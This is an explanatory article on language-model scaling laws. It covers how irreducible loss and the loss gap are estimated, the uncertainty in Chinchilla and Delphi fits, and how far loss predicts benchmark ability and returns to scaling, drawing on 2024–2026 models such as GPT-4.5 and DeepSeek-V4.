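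Filtering the text changes the irreducible loss even when the formula stays the same. Suppose half the bytes in a collection are repetitive menus and legal notices, with an entropy of 0.2 bits per byte, and the other half are articles, with an entropy of 0.6. The collection's irreducible loss is 0.4 bits per byte. Removing the menus and notices raises it to 0.6, even though models predict the articles as well as before. Henighan and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. Their fitted irreducible loss fell from 3.12 to 2.64 to 2.20 nats per token as they increased the resolution of the same pictures from 8×8 to 16×16 to 32×32 pixels.

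Filtering only the training text doesn't change the entropy of a fixed test text, but it can change the estimate of irreducible loss. If the filter removes all examples of a kind of writing that appears in the test, larger models will keep predicting that writing badly, and a curve fit may include the resulting loss in that estimate.

### The limit set by the supply of text

With a fixed amount of training text, a model's loss can't fall as low as the entropy, however large the model is. In the Chinchilla formula, the limit is E + B/D^β. With 30 trillion tokens and no repetition, this is above the irreducible loss, E, by 0.025 nats per token using the refitted constants and 0.059 using the original ones. If a developer kept enlarging its models without adding text, their losses would level off at this limit, which could easily be mistaken for the irreducible loss.

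Cagnetta and colleagues offer an explanation for where this extra loss comes from. A model can learn to use a word from far back only if the connection between distant tokens stands out from chance in the training data. Connections weaken with distance n, roughly as n^−β. (This β describes the text and is not the data exponent of the Chinchilla law.) The random noise in the counts shrinks with the number of training tokens P, as one over its square root. Setting the two equal gives the greatest useful distance:

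n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

For WikiText, β is about 0.94, so ten times as much text lets a model use context from about 3.4 times as far back. With limited text, the loss cannot fall much below the entropy at that distance, even if the model's context window is much longer. Cagnetta and colleagues combined this with the rate at which entropy declines with distance, and predicted that the gap between the loss and its limit would shrink as P^(−γ/(2β)), which is P^−0.141 for WikiText. The models they trained followed the prediction closely.

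In the theory, the limit from scarce text depends on the language itself, but the theory may not apply to every method of learning. In a simplified artificial language, a non-transformer type of network learned more from the same data than the theory allows. Cagnetta and colleagues also leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

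### What stays well defined

The irreducible loss is a definite number once someone specifies the kind of text and the context length. It is the lowest achievable average loss, which Cagnetta and colleagues call H_n for a context of n tokens. It doesn't depend on the model, the formula or the amount of training data, which affect only how closely researchers can estimate it.

"Kind of text" has to mean the wider population from which the documents came, including pages that people could have written but didn't. The relevant entropy is that population's, because a predictor that had memorised a particular set of documents would have almost no loss on it. For the August text, the population is roughly long English web prose that mentions a date in summer 2026. A different rule for selecting pages would define a different population, with its own irreducible loss.

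Researchers also can't measure the irreducible loss by counting what follows each context, because long contexts rarely repeat. Cagnetta and colleagues instead train models on more and more text and watch their losses settle towards a common curve. For short contexts the losses do settle, so the estimate is fairly secure. At the context lengths that frontier models use, the losses are still falling, so researchers have to extrapolate.

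## Calculating the gap and its margin of error

The gap is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small percentage error in either number becomes a large percentage error in the gap. If a model's loss is 1.864 nats per token and the irreducible loss is 1.817, the gap is 0.047. A 1 percent error in either number then changes the gap by about 40 percent. Calculating the gap once with a loss reconstructed by an outsider and once with a loss measured by researchers helps show which number contributes more of the error.

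### With a reconstructed loss

The reconstruction for a closed model starts from an assumed 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 2.04 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. The table shows the results of the Chinchilla law for these values, using both the unrounded original constants and the refitted ones from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Nats per token | Original constants | Refit |
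|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite model size | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Penalty for finite training text | 0.054 | 0.022 |
| Gap (sum of the penalties) | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Loss | 1.775 | 1.864 |

(With the rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, the gap is 0.090.)

The refit gives a higher loss than the original fit but a smaller gap. Nearly all of the disagreement about the gap comes from the penalty for finite training text. The experiments used at most about an eightieth of this much text, and they leave the size of this penalty uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B, the constant in the penalty's numerator, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

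The guess about compute affects the estimated gap less than the choice of constants does. Halving or doubling the compute changes the gap by 10 to 13 percent, while switching from the original constants to the refit lowers it by 42 percent. To get a gap of 0.082 from the refit, an outsider would have to assume about 1/22 as much compute.

Suppose the developer then published the model's real loss on DeepMind's training mixture, the text that both floors describe, and it was 1.85. The gap would be 0.157 with the original floor and 0.033 with the refitted one. These gaps differ by 0.124, compared with 0.034 in the reconstruction. There, the fit with the lower floor also predicted a lower loss, so subtracting the floor cancelled much of the difference between the fits. A measured loss doesn't depend on the fit, so the gaps differ by the full difference between the two estimates of E.

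The published loss would still be useful evidence, because 1.85 is much closer to the refit's prediction than to the original fit's. But for a modern model the evidence would be weak, since a change in training methods could also explain why the loss differs from a prediction. Even if we trust the refit completely, its estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, or about ±0.06 at 95 percent confidence, so the gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.09.

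### With a measured loss

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on the August 2026 web text at 0.3337 nats per byte, so it doesn't need to be reconstructed. They also estimated a range for the irreducible loss of the same text, with this model's loss as the upper end. The table shows the gaps for this model and the older DeepSeek-V3-Base, calculated by subtracting the low, central and high values of that range from each model's loss.

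| Irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Gap of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Gap as share of its loss | Gap of DeepSeek-V3-Base | Share of the older model's gap that the newer one closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 0.074 | 22% | 0.105 | 30% |
| 0.317 | 0.016 | 5% | 0.048 | 66% |
| 0.334 | 0 | 0% | 0.032 | 100% |

Every row uses the same two losses, so the improvement from the older model to the newer one is always 0.032 nats per byte. The uncertainty in the gap comes entirely from the irreducible loss. Depending on its value, the improvement could be less than a third of the possible reduction in loss, or all of it.

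The zero in the last row would mean that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base predicts the text perfectly, which hardly anyone would believe. The upper figure of 0.074 is also uncertain because it depends on the fitted formula.

Averaging the predictions of several models can show that the gap is above zero even when the floor is unknown. If the averaged predictions have a lower loss than the models have on their own, the models' average gap is at least the size of that drop. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the predictions of three Delphi models of 9.7 billion parameters, the loss fell from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, so the average gap of those models was at least 0.011. Doing the same with the strongest open-weight models could replace the zero in the table with a more realistic lower limit, although it would not give an upper limit and the models' different tokenizers would make the averaging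 harder.

An uncertain floor also makes any calculation based on the gap uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how large Pythia models would have to be for an average of two to beat a single model twice the size, trained on the same text. Their answer was between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per model, depending on which floor in their range they used.

### What one published loss would change

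The open-weight comparison suggested that a leading closed model had a loss of 0.30 to 0.334 nats per byte on the August text. The irreducible loss could be anywhere from 0.260 to the model's own loss, so the gap between the two could be from zero to 0.074.

If the developer published a measured loss of 0.334, this range would stay the same. A value of 0.317 would narrow it to between zero and 0.057, and a value of 0.300 to between zero and 0.040, because the irreducible loss can't be higher than a loss that a model has already reached. A loss of 0.300 would even rule out the current central estimate of 0.317. But no single published loss would raise the lower limit of the gap above zero.

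A forecast also requires knowing how fast the loss falls as compute grows, which can't be calculated from a single loss. An outsider would have to borrow that rate from someone else's models, and the available rates differ. With the refitted Chinchilla law and a fixed ratio of text to parameters, ten times the compute removes about 34 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues fitted the text losses of their models with an exponent of about 0.097, so ten times the compute removes only 20 percent. Even with one rate, the forecast is as uncertain as the gap itself. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, removing 34 percent of each gap in the table gives an improvement of 0.025, 0.006 or zero nats per byte.

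### What a series of losses would change

Losses from a series of smaller runs with the same training recipe, scored on the same text, are much more useful than the final model's loss alone, provided the developer also publishes the compute for each run. An outsider could then fit the slope and the irreducible loss together and check whether the final model falls on the fitted curve. OpenAI had such a series when it predicted GPT-4's loss.

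Unlike outsiders, a model's developer therefore knows how much its loss falls when it spends ten times as much on training, and whether the latest run did better or worse than expected from the smaller ones. If it varied model size and the amount of training text separately, it can also estimate how much of the remaining gap comes from each. A developer that has tested several designs on the same text can require their curves to share one floor, as Chen and colleagues and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did.

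The largest runs in the series matter most to the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a page about a later training stage of the Delphi models, lets readers remove the largest of the small runs from a fit. Removing them makes the predictions for bigger models worse, and removing more runs makes the fit fail. A developer that published only its smallest experiments would reveal little about its frontier model.

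Several curves can fit even a good series of losses. *Ambiguous Fits* tests this on four published series, including Delphi and the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. It fits a curve to each series with the standard procedure, then searches for other curves of the same formula that match the losses at least as closely. It then compares the curves that give the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the series. The compute needed to reach a given loss differs between these curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series.

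Some of this spread comes from imperfect fitting. The standard procedure stopped with fitting errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible value, so many other curves could fit the data at least as well. Better software would reduce the spread but not eliminate it. In an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit gave estimates of the required compute that differed by a factor of about 75. Similarly, in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for analysing scaling, the Chinchilla formula could match the data without recovering the constants that had generated them, even though it extrapolated losses better than a simple power law.

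A developer can't observe the loss curve beyond its largest run. It also can't tell from its own series of training losses whether the fitted floor is the entropy of the text or just the level at which its own kind of model would stop improving. Outsiders would face the same limits even if the developer published the series.

### The next tenfold increase in compute

Developers usually want to know what loss the next, larger run will reach, which depends less on the irreducible loss than the gap does. The table starts from Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and shows the predicted fall in loss under each version of the scaling law as compute grows. For ten times the compute, parameters and tokens are each multiplied by the square root of 10, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion.

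| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Fall in loss, original constants | Fall in loss, refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| 100 times | 0.115 | 0.088 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 times | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| Unlimited | 0.227 | 0.157 | 0.071 |

The last row is the total gap. The two fits' estimates of it differ by 0.071 nats per token, but their estimates of how far the next tenfold increase would lower the loss differ by only 0.015. Their predictions of the loss itself, 1.854 and 1.921, differ by 0.067, but a developer that has measured Chinchilla's loss can subtract the expected fall from that measurement instead.

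The floor matters less here because it is the same before and after the increase, so it cancels. It still has an indirect effect through the other constants:

fall in loss = gap × share of the gap that the extra compute removes

The original constants give a gap of 0.227, and ten times the compute removes 30 percent of it. The refit gives a smaller gap, 0.157, but ten times the compute removes a larger share of it, 34 percent. These differences partly offset each other because both curves have to match the same runs. The original constants predict a fall in loss 28 percent larger than the refit does for the next tenfold increase in compute, and 45 percent larger for unlimited compute.

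The offset works only when the slope and the floor come from the same fit. An outsider who combines a measured loss with a floor from one study and a slope from another does not get this offset, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base above.

### Marin's forecast with Delphi

The Marin project's Delphi models, described in a May 2026 post, are the best public test of how far such forecasts can extrapolate. All of them follow one recipe, which sets the model size and training settings for each compute budget. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the project used the smaller models to predict the largest one's final loss and registered the forecast in advance. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the result and took 300 times less compute than the run.

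That result is impressive, but it comes from a single run. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods of forecasting loss on Paloma, a test set drawn from many kinds of text, for seven Delphi runs with 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average. A plain Chinchilla fit to 81 smaller runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. The most accurate method, which used machine learning to correct the Chinchilla fit, missed by 0.009 on average. Its error was 0.005 to 0.006 at the two smaller budgets and 0.032 at the largest, which was 333 times beyond the fitted runs. Marin's success therefore doesn't mean that an outsider could expect similar accuracy from applying a standard formula to a closed model.

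What the forecast implies about irreducible loss depends on how much one trusts the formula. If the refitted Chinchilla law, for example, were exactly right and the losses of the small runs contained no noise, an accurate forecast this far beyond the fitted compute would constrain the irreducible loss tightly. Changing the irreducible loss by 0.01 nats while still matching the small runs would change the prediction at 10^23 FLOP by about 0.2 percent. A forecast at only five or ten times the fitted compute would be a much weaker test.

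But the forecast cannot show that the formula holds beyond the largest run. Suppose the true loss has an extra component that shrinks slowly, in proportion to compute to the power of −0.03, and is still 0.10 nats at 10^23 FLOP. Suppose also that the true floor is 1.717, which is 0.10 lower than in the refit, so that the loss at 10^23 FLOP is unchanged. Someone who fits a power law plus a constant to runs at 3 × 10^18, 3 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP will predict the loss at 10^23 FLOP to within 0.2 percent, as Marin did. But the fitted floor will be 1.805, because the fit treats most of the slow component as irreducible.

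A slow component of some kind is plausible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a formula with one term for model size to one that adds a second term, which shrinks more slowly. Both formulas had a typical error of 0.0032 nats per byte when the researchers left out one size of Qwen model at a time and predicted its loss on the August text. Their other tests did not consistently favour either formula.

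In the example, the true gap at 10^23 FLOP is 0.31 nats per token, but subtracting the fitted floor from the measured loss gives 0.23. A developer could match Marin's accuracy and still underestimate its model's distance from irreducible loss by more than a quarter.

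## What the gap says about the benefits of scaling

If a developer published its model's loss, and researchers agreed on the irreducible loss of the same text, outsiders could calculate the gap. But people who ask how much scaling can still help usually want to know what larger models will be able to do, and they can't tell that from a gap of, say, 0.05 nats per token without knowing how loss relates to ability.

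### From the gap to skills

Kaplan and colleagues expected a lower loss to lead to better performance on useful tasks, but they left this for later research to test. They also conjectured that sudden changes in what models can do might not show up in a smoothly falling loss. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, which grows smoothly and doesn't show which inventions are behind the growth.

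Arora and Goyal tried to derive the connection. Their argument has four steps:

1. Understanding a piece of text takes several skills at once, such as working out what a pronoun refers to.
2. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model has understood the text. As in the example of the councilmen and the demonstrators, all of the model's loss on the question is reducible.
3. The model's average loss on such questions stays close to its gap on ordinary text.
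4. The gap roughly halves when a developer multiplies both the parameters and the training text by ten, so the loss on the questions roughly halves too.

They then show that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. With 10,000 skills there are over 400 trillion possible groups of four, too many for the training text to include them all. A model that handles a good share of them must therefore have learned to combine skills in new ways.

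The third step, which matters most, is an assumption. Arora and Goyal prove only that, where the gap is ε nats, there is a two-option question that the model gets wrong with a probability of at most √(2ε). This limit is 32 percent for a gap of 0.05 nats and 22 percent for half that gap. But the question asks which of two lists contains the next word. Arora and Goyal call such questions fairly artificial, and their proof doesn't cover the questions people actually want answered.

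### Telling a model's text from a person's

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, converted the gap into a length of text, a method Barnett called the direct approach. Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge knows the true probabilities, p, and the model's, q. Each token changes the logarithm of the odds in favour of a person by log(p/q). If a person did write the text, the average change per token is the KL divergence, which is the gap. A judge who starts at even odds and wants odds of 99 to 1 needs log 99, or 4.6 nats, of evidence. Therefore

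tokens needed ≈ log 99 / gap

A gap of 0.05 nats per token gives a length of 92 tokens, and a gap of 0.09 gives 51. (Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula, which allows for a judge who sometimes stops at the wrong answer, gives about 90 and 50.) *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out that halving the gap doubles the length.

This length is uncertain because the irreducible loss is uncertain. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the August 2026 web text, the judge would need 62 bytes, or about ten words, if the irreducible loss is at the low end of its range, and about 275 bytes at the central estimate. If the gap is zero, no amount of text would be enough.

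No real person is such a good judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence in each token by a "slowdown" factor, which they guessed was probably between 10 and 289. At a gap of 0.05, a human expert would then need between about 900 and 27,000 tokens. They proposed measuring the factor with volunteers who reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it.

The method then infers ability from the principle that "indistinguishability implies competence". If experts can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones even after reading a whole paper, the model can presumably do the work that goes into a paper. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go very well in a style that no human would use. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the compute needed for an ability, and a model with a large gap may still be very capable.

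Barnett and Besiroglu also had to guess how long a text the model must sustain to transform the economy, and their range was about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens. The table combines their guesses with odds of 99 to 1 and the refitted Chinchilla law, at 20 training tokens per parameter. The middle row uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Slowdown of the judge | Length of text (tokens) | Gap required (nats per token) | Compute required (FLOP) |
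|---|---|---|---|
| 289 | 3,100 | 0.42 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 53 | 21,000 | 0.012 | 1 × 10^30 |
| 10 | 142,000 | 0.0003 | 8 × 10^38 |

The outer rows combine extreme guesses, so they are less likely than the middle one. The first row can't be right, because Chinchilla used nearly 300 times as much compute in 2022 without transforming the economy. The choice of scaling law also matters. With the original constants, the middle row would require 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a difference of a factor of about 160, but this is small compared with the 17 orders of magnitude between the first row and the last. Even someone who knew the scaling law exactly would learn little from this method about when models will gain a given ability.

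In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett gave a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, but said the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) calls the idea elegant but notes that the underlying scaling laws have many degrees of freedom.

Critics also objected that the floor has nothing to do with human-level reasoning, because a fitted floor is only the loss that one kind of model would reach on one body of text, and because people predict tokens worse than language models do. Barnett partly accepted the first point. He argued that the fitted floor should match the entropy of the text if the class of models is flexible enough, though a limited context window could prevent this. To the second, he replied that the method depends on whether people can tell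 a model's long outputs from human ones, not on how well they predict tokens, and that human-level performance would come slightly above the floor.

The second answer is convincing, but the test has another problem. The loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while the judge may be reading the model's text. Suppose a model matches human writers perfectly except that 2 percent of its tokens are ones no human would write. Its gap on human text is only −log 0.98, or 0.02 nats, which suggests that a judge would need about 230 tokens. But a judge reading the model's own output will meet one of these tokens after 50 tokens on average, and will then know that a human didn't write the text. Barnett and Besiroglu's formulas treat the two cases separately, but a published loss would give outsiders only the gap on human text.

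### What an average hides

The loss weights every token equally. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, and 50 of them are predictable only to a reader who has followed the argument. One new model lowers the loss on each of those 50 by 2 nats and leaves the rest unchanged. Another lowers the loss on every token by 0.01 nats because it has become slightly better at punctuation and stock phrases. Both models reduce the average loss by 0.01 nats, but only the first has become better at following arguments.

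*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* argues that training favours common patterns because learning them lowers the loss most, but people care about only some of those patterns. A comment on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* applies this to science. Developers have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can get, so adding other text could keep lowering the overall loss without improving scientific ability.

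Loss can track ability less closely when the training data also changes. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Among models trained on the same mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, loss and related measures explained over 95 percent of the variation in benchmark accuracy. Models trained only on C4 web text did no better than guessing on code and mathematics but still did well on eight other benchmarks, a difference that could not have been detected from their loss on web pages.

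Loss is a good guide to ability when a developer changes only the scale of training, but a worse one when the data or the tokenizer changes too. Models from different developers nearly always differ in all three. Arora and Goyal also mention that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks.

Post-training weakens the connection further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models of similar compute. The base models were already close on MMLU-Pro, which is mostly a test of knowledge, but far behind on hard mathematics problems and following instructions. Pretraining loss therefore seems to be a better guide to what a model knows than to how well it reasons.

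The change over time is even larger. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models with 13 billion parameters would exceed. Between the start and end of their data, it rose from 3 to 94 percent on the mathematics test and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Later models of that size also trained on more text, but under the refitted Chinchilla law, going from 1 trillion to 15 trillion training tokens lowers a 13-billion-parameter model's loss by only about 0.05 nats. That leaves a gap of 0.18 nats, which is larger than Chinchilla's. The law doesn't account for better data and methods, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted a score of 94 percent from that gap.

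Spending more compute on each answer can also improve a model's results without changing its parameters or loss. Reasoning models do this by writing long chains of thought. Krajewski and colleagues measured a simpler version, in which a model gets several attempts at a coding problem and passes if any of them works. The pass rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and models with more training compute gained more from each increase. Pretraining therefore still matters for such models, but the same model can produce very different results depending on how much compute is spent on each answer.

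### Forecasting ability without the loss

Anyone who knows a model's compute may not need the gap at all. If the gap follows a power law, gap = aC^(−b), then

log gap = log a − b × log C

A chart of benchmark scores against the logarithm of the gap is therefore the chart against the logarithm of compute, flipped and rescaled. For models that share a training recipe, the gap adds no information about scores beyond compute, so a forecaster can leave out the irreducible loss. The gap helps only when two models with the same compute have different losses, for example because one developer has better methods.

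Krajewski and colleagues made such a forecast directly from compute. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they used the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy on a benchmark, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The formula has no equivalent of the irreducible loss, because a perfect model would answer every question correctly. Ambiguous or mislabelled questions can lower the highest possible score, but people can find those by checking the questions, which is much easier than finding the entropy of a text.

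The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points, or 4.7 percent of the score. The error was smallest on a set of science questions, at 0.6 percent, and largest on a coding test, at 13 percent.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct method with the usual two-step one, which predicts a loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss. The direct method had an average error of 2.0 percent, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 6.4 and 6.7 percent, even though they had measured every loss themselves. The two-step method often fitted the smaller runs better but predicted the larger ones worse, which the researchers attributed to errors in the first step growing in the second.

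These results come from one training recipe, without post-training, and from a short extrapolation of 6.7 times. Benchmark performance also doesn't always scale this predictably. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* discusses an analysis by Lourie, Hu and Cho in which only 39 percent of 46 tasks scaled predictably. It also questions whether different people would agree on which plots show predictable scaling, so the true share may be higher or lower.

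Zhang and colleagues studied post-trained models, which are the ones people use. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing checkpoints and 2,400 more that they evaluated themselves, all released from 2022 to March 2026. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of pretraining compute, placed so that 98 percent of models should be on or below it. The curve estimates the best score a developer can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimate is 83 percent on the instruction-following test, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on the mathematics test.

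To test whether the curves last, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. The share of newer models on or below the curve missed the intended 98 percent by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. This improvement is modest, but the measure doesn't show how close the best models come to the curve. On a measure that includes distance from the curve, the error was about a fifth lower than for the flat line. Four of the six benchmarks were stable from period to period. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old curve, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low.

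Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so the results don't show what a much larger model would score. Their method also requires an estimate of pretraining compute, which developers rarely disclose. For outsiders who want to forecast a model's ability, the lack of compute figures is a bigger obstacle than the lack of published losses.

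### The disappointing models of 2024 and GPT-4.5

The press reports of late 2024 about disappointing models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what a published loss could have settled. Many people summarised the reports as "scaling is breaking down", which can mean at least three things:

1. The loss trend broke, so that larger runs ended with higher losses than the fitted curve predicted.
2. Compute growth slowed, so that new models improved less because developers had scaled them up less.
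3. Each drop in loss bought less, so that the loss fell as predicted but the models became less useful than developers had hoped.

A developer could have settled the first claim by publishing a series of losses like the one described in the previous section, but the final loss alone would not have been enough.

Even with a full series, people can see a break where there is none. A power law is a straight line on a plot of the gap against compute with both axes logarithmic, but only if researchers subtract the right floor. If losses follow the refitted Chinchilla law exactly from 1.2 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute removes 34 percent of the gap. Someone who subtracts 1.70 instead of 1.82 will calculate that the first tenfold increase removes 29 percent and the fourth only about 22, and may conclude that scaling is slowing down.

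Some researchers think the trend breaks. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) start from evidence that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than expected. They split the loss into three components and find that only one, which they call error-entropy, reliably follows a power law. The other two hardly change with size. Error-entropy makes up a smaller share of the loss as models grow, and Yan and colleagues think this explains the slowdown. However, components that hardly change with size act much like the constant E in the Chinchilla law, so at least part of the slowdown may be the ordinary flattening of a loss curve as it approaches its floor.

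A published loss would not have settled the second claim, which is about compute. To settle the third, outsiders would have needed both the losses and some measure of what the models could do. Public benchmarks and users' opinions provided that measure, but without the losses, outsiders could not distinguish the third claim from the first.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the clearest case. Outsiders estimated that OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute for it as for GPT-4, so slower compute growth can't explain its disappointing reception. According to Mark Chen, the model performed as OpenAI had predicted from its earlier models. If he meant the loss, the first claim was false as well. Yet many users found the improvement small for such an expensive model, OpenAI's reasoning models were already better at competition mathematics, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from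 its API within months.

The third claim is therefore the most likely explanation. If GPT-4.5 followed a curve like the refitted Chinchilla law, the extra compute removed about a third of the gap between GPT-4's loss and the irreducible loss. OpenAI may well have reached the loss the curve predicts and still have been disappointed with the product. Publishing the loss would not have changed what users thought of the model.

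Scaling laws always had diminishing returns, which explains some of the disappointment. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that the steady lines in Kaplan and colleagues' graphs look better than they are. With their exponent of 0.050 for compute, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve* points out that "scaling works" means only that the loss keeps falling.

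The second claim became more plausible after GPT-4.5, if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. That would mean the returns to pretraining had fallen relative to those of post-training, which can happen even while the loss keeps falling as scaling laws predict.

### Capability indices in 2026

Measured ability has continued to rise since then, though outsiders don't know the training losses of the leading closed models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. That is a rise of about 16 points in 13 months, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

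The index is also an imperfect measure of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, so a rise from 150 to 166 may not be the same improvement as one from 134 to 150. Similarly, it says that the relationship between loss and ability is probably non-linear.

A single score also can't show differences between kinds of ability. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on Epoch AI's index for mathematics, at 170, but on software engineering it scores 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A comparison of the two models' losses on the same text could put only one of them ahead.

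The index's main weakness as a guide to whether to keep scaling pretraining is that it measures finished products. A higher score can come from a better base model, better post-training or more compute per answer. Base-model losses measured on the same text would help separate the first cause from the other two, even if the irreducible loss were unknown.
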